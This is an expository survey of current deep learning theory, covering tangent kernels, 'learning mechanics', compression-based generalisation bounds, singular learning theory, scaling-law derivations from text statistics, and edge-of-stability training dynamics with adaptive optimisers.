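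*Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a post from October 2025, tests whether the leading eigenvectors of a trained network's tangent kernel match the features the network uses, which interpretability researchers want to recover. It uses two small models whose features are known. One has to store more features than it has neurons, and the other learns modular addition. In both, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the leading group, and the eigenvectors in that group matched the known features. In the second model, changes in the eigenvalues during training also marked the onset of grokking. The method finds features the network has already learned but does not explain how it learned them. Results from two toy models also don't show that the same sharp drop would appear in a large language model, where there is no list of true features to check against.

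## What a theory of deep learning would have to capture

A kernel taken from a trained network can reproduce the network's predictions, but computing it requires training the network first. The kernel at initialisation needs no training, but it doesn't capture how the features change. Some researchers expect a new theory of the training process to fill this gap. Others think the main puzzle, why networks that can memorise their training data still predict well on new data, had a good answer decades ago.

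### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because gradients push a network through the space of its parameters much as forces push a body through ordinary space. They want the theory to be:

- fundamental, starting from the equations of training and eventually deriving any assumption it makes on the way;
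- mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative statements;
- predictive, so that simple, repeatable measurements can check it;
- comprehensive, covering training, hidden features and final weights together;
- intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical complexity;
- useful, for instance by reducing hyperparameter tuning, guiding the design of data sets and supporting work on AI safety;
- humble, with explicit limits.

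Tangent-kernel regression meets most of these requirements, but it isn't comprehensive because its hidden features stay fixed. Simon and colleagues therefore compare kernels to the hydrogen atom in physics, a case simple enough to solve exactly that still helps us understand harder ones.

Their other main solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no neuron cut-offs. Its output is linear in the input, but its training is not linear in the weights. Suppose such a network learns two independent parts of a target, with strengths 4 and 1. It represents each part as a product of two weights, and each product starts at 0.001. The strong part is half learned at time 1.04, when the weak part is less than 1 per cent learned. The weak part is half learned at 3.45. A fixed linear kernel would learn both parts at the same relative speed if the inputs varied equally in both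 directions, whereas in the deep linear network the labels determine the order of learning.

Simon and colleagues count such solvable cases as one of five lines of evidence. The others are informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. For example, diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise, turned the same noise into nearly identical images even when their architectures differed.

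*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defends the kernel more strongly, arguing that it generalises well and should not be discarded for lacking feature learning. The paper also suggests that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple. But in its own experiments, the last hidden layer of very wide ReLU networks moved substantially from its initial state, which counts against the fixed kernel.

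Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that theorists have only recently had so much to measure in large models, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by pointing to partial theories that already help, such as the rules for copying learning rates from small models to large ones. They also accept that a model's goals and personality need study at a higher level, just as psychology does not reduce to physics in practice.

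Their weakest answer is to the suggestion that AI will work out the theory before people do. They expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, but that is a forecast about AI progress, not an argument about theory. They also say that human oversight of AI will need a theory people can understand, and that reason holds whether people or AI find the theory.

How rigorous the theory has to be is a separate question. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Simon and colleagues also want a mathematical theory, but they prioritize accurate predictions of typical behaviour over worst-case proofs.

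### Older theories of generalisation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. The classical theory that struggled with random labels penalises a method for the size of the whole set of functions it might return. Other theories, also decades old, ask how probable the returned function was before anyone saw the data. Fix a probability P(h) for every function h in advance. Then, with n training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

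true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

We can assign a higher probability P(h) to functions that a short file can describe. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69 times the file's length in bits. If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 2 kilobytes, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error is at most about 33 per cent.

A network that memorised random labels for ten classes has a true error of about 90 per cent, so the same formula implies that its file is almost certainly at least about 15 kilobytes. The formula therefore gives different results for two training runs that differ only in their labels. Wilson reports that the best bounds of this general type are surprisingly tight. One guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

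Wilson attributes good generalisation to combining a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. A polynomial of degree 150 behaves this way if the penalty on each coefficient grows with the degree of its term. It fits simple data smoothly but can still fit pure noise. A Gaussian process also reproduced the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels, which agrees with Belkin and colleagues' findings for kernels.

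*Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) sets out a programme with three parts: having many more parameters than examples makes training easy, the training algorithm favours some of the functions that fit over others, and fitting noise can be harmless, an effect the paper calls benign overfitting. Kernel theory can show how benign overfitting works. Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction of eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 of eigenvalue 0.0001, the target equals the strong eigenfunction, and the label noise has variance 0.1. With 100 examples and no ridge, the regression fits every noisy label, but the learning-curve equations give a test error of 0.102, barely above the noise. The earlier kernel, with only a hundred weak eigenfunctions, had an error of about 10 with the same number of examples. With 10,000, the regression spreads the noise across so many eigenfunctions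 that it has almost no effect on new inputs.

These accounts predict that a large network can reach zero training error and still do well on new data, and that a successful run will end in a compressible network. But the compression bound can be computed only after training, and it gives an upper limit on the error, not the error itself or the time needed to reach it. Simon and colleagues think the principles are probably right, but they also think that explaining how training produces this simplicity requires studying training in detail.

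Wilson makes a strong case that memorisation does not refute all existing theory, but his argument doesn't fill the gap in the kernel account, and he doesn't claim that it does. He writes that networks are distinctive largely because they learn features, which amounts to learning a measure of similarity. For example, two photographs of faces turned at the same angle can differ in nearly every pixel, yet a network trained to predict the angle learns to treat them as similar. He says it is not entirely clear why networks do this so efficiently.

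### Transitions and temperature

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009, also starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. In Bayesian learning with n examples, each region of parameter space gets an approximate score, and the region with the lowest score dominates:

score = n × loss + λ ln n

Here λ measures how quickly the region's volume shrinks as one demands a lower loss. For ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, but for networks it can be much smaller.

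Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 50. The simple solution dominates up to about 43,000 examples, after which the complicated one does. Researchers who apply the theory to training expect a run to go through a series of such transitions. But the formula describes Bayesian averaging as the data grow, so applying it to the steps of gradient descent requires a further argument. Simon and colleagues think this programme has the same goal but uses different tools.

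*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* treats the randomness of small batches like a temperature. Its main prediction is that noisy training escapes from sharply curved minima of the loss and settles in flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The same approach predicts that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, leaves training almost unchanged. Engineers use this rule for stochastic gradient descent. For Adam, the corresponding theory predicts that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

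Flatness is hard to define because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes the curvature of the loss but not the network's function. The review addresses this by considering the volume of good solutions around a point instead of the curvature at that point.

Wilson and the review also disagree about how much noise matters. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set generalised nearly as well as training on small batches. In another experiment, researchers drew random weights until the loss was low, and the resulting networks were competitive with trained ones. He concludes that noise can help but isn't necessary. If so, the architecture and the data mostly explain generalisation, and a theory of the optimiser would mainly explain the speed and stability of training.

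### Predicting the scaling exponent

One test of a theory is whether it can predict how fast test error falls with more data. Fixed-kernel theory can do this for kernels, in some cases from the raw data alone, but it predicted the wrong exponent for this decline in the convolutional networks that Vyas and colleagues trained. Calculations that let features change during training give more accurate exponents in simplified models.

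The best attempt so far for language models, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), does not use a kernel. It starts from two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards a floor, and the excess above it shrinks as n^(−γ).

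In a training set of P tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√P, so the model can detect real correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), which the team call its prediction horizon. If the model quickly learns everything within the horizon, only longer contexts could remove the remaining uncertainty, and the loss falls towards the floor as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185 for the excess loss. Ten times as much text should make the horizon 3.7 times as long and reduce the excess loss by 35 per cent. Halving the excess loss should take about 42 times as much text. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, and halving should take about 136 times as much. Results from transformers trained from scratch agreed with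 both predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range tested.

This is the closest match yet between a theory and the scaling exponents of real language models, but it doesn't fully predict them before training. Counting pairs of tokens gives β, but γ came from the losses of large models already trained on the same text. The usable horizon in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernels to violate the assumption of fast learning within the horizon, because the number of possible patterns grows very rapidly with context length.

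### Why curvature settles near 2 divided by the learning rate

The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the most curved direction. If a weight x has the loss ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. At η = 0.01, x grows in magnitude if the sharpness exceeds 200. If the sharpness is 210, each step reverses the sign of x and makes it 10 per cent larger, so after 50 steps it is more than a hundred times its original size.

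In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full data set at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, although one would expect successful training to stay well below this threshold. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over the long run.

Fixed-kernel theory gives the right threshold but doesn't capture the rise in sharpness during training. For a linearised network with squared loss, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training examples, so it stays constant because the kernel does. In the two-example kernel it is 1½, so training diverges at any learning rate above 4/3. Cohen's team found that the rise is weaker in wider networks, as the infinite-width theory implies, and stronger in deeper networks and with larger data sets.

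If the learning rate η is too high for the initial kernel, a wide network can leave the kernel regime by itself. According to *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), its features then change until the sharpness drops below 2/η, after which training converges. The fixed-kernel picture can also fail when the weights change very little. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) found that sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η even in networks whose weights changed by several orders of magnitude less than their initial size.

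Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022) proved in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* that adding only the second-order term to the linearised model is enough to produce both effects. The second-order correction that Vyas and colleagues tried did not reproduce their network's scaling exponent, so a model that explains the curvature can still fail to predict test error.

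A loss with two parameters, x and s, shows why the sharpness stops rising. Let the loss be ½sx² − ½s, so that s is the curvature in the x direction, and let the learning rate be 0.01. While x is tiny, each step raises s by about 0.005, because a larger s lowers the loss. Once s passes 200, x flips sign and grows at every step. The slope with respect to s is ½x² − ½, so each step lowers s once |x| exceeds 1. When s falls below 200, x shrinks, and s rises again once |x| is below 1. The curvature cycles around 200, and x² averages about 1 over the cycle.

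Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a theory for real networks. They average over the oscillations and follow the smooth path that remains:

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. σ² takes the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η when it would otherwise rise. With one oscillating direction, this removes the part of the loss gradient that would increase the sharpness. In the two-parameter example, none of the gradient is left, so progress stops, but a real network can lower its loss in other directions.

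A vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01 reached a sharpness of 200 at around step 2,900. The equation predicted the size of the oscillations and stayed close to the network's weights, while the usual continuous-time approximation drifted away. That approximation assumes infinitely small steps, as do most theories of moving kernels, so those theories leave out an effect that changes which weights full-batch training reaches.

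Cohen and colleagues take the hovering as an observed fact when they choose σ². Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, looks for a reason in pairs of successive positions, w and w′, and defines

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The slope of A is zero exactly where gradient descent either stands still or jumps back and forth between two positions. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived the averaged equation from A. They separate three motions by speed: the flipping from step to step, the slower growth and shrinking of the oscillations, and the gradual drift of the network. The averaged equation keeps only the drift.

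No one has yet explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks, though theorists have proved that it does in deep linear ones. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle.

Most of this evidence comes from training on the full data set at every step. With small batches, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a stochastic version of the threshold that also depends on the batch size. Large models show signs of the same process. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found rising sharpness in a model with 7 billion parameters. Engineers normally lower the learning rate during pretraining, which raises the threshold. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that an approximate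 measure of sharpness rose during the pretraining of five language models, and it gives this rise as the reason longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning.

### Accounting for adaptive optimisers

Kernel theory can include Adam, as Sernau's modified version did, but a theory with fixed features can't explain how the optimiser changes the features or why its steps are the size they are.

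The averaged equations give a partial answer. RMSProp is Adam without momentum. In a simplified form that uses one running average ν of the squared gradient for all the weights, its effective step is η/√ν, where η is the learning rate. If the step is too large for the current sharpness S, the weights oscillate, the gradients grow, and ν rises until the step is small enough. If the step is too small, the oscillations die down, ν falls and the step grows. The optimiser therefore settles at an effective step of about 2/S. If the sharpness falls from 200 to 50, the step grows from 0.01 to 0.04 with η unchanged.

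Cohen and colleagues also found that these optimisers move towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps. Regis and Chewi have since extended the equations to momentum, Adam and AdamW. On a small fully connected network trained with AdamW, their equations followed the actual run more closely than a version that left out the oscillations.

The equations describe the path an adaptive optimiser takes, but only for training on the full data set. They don't explain why Adam and the newer optimiser Muon consistently beat plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

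### The structure of real data

No learning method does well on every possible data set, so a theory that predicts test error has to include some description of the data. Some sceptics say a theory of data is all we need, but Simon and colleagues reply that we also need a theory of how a network learns from data.

The short description of the data that Karkada and colleagues used is often enough for kernels on images, but the transformers that Turnbull and Simon trained were sensitive to finer statistics.

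Many theorists expect language to require a different description, because sentences are built from phrases, which are built from words. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that kernels and shallow networks fail to learn even toy grammars with this nested structure. Their theory of scaling doesn't model the hierarchy directly, but they think the hierarchy may be why correlations in text decay as a power law with distance.

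Wilson's description is more general. He argues that real data tend to have short descriptions, that networks prefer functions with short descriptions, and that this match lets one architecture handle images, text and tables. The length of the shortest description cannot be computed in general, though any compressed file gives an upper limit on it. The idea is therefore useful for proving bounds, but it is hard to derive an exponent from it.

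Evidence also suggests that the data alone do not determine the exponent. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on sequences from random walks on graphs and found power-law learning curves even though the data contained no explicit power laws. On toy hierarchical sequences, where transformers behave as the horizon theory predicts, convolutional networks can do better because they reuse the same filters at every position.
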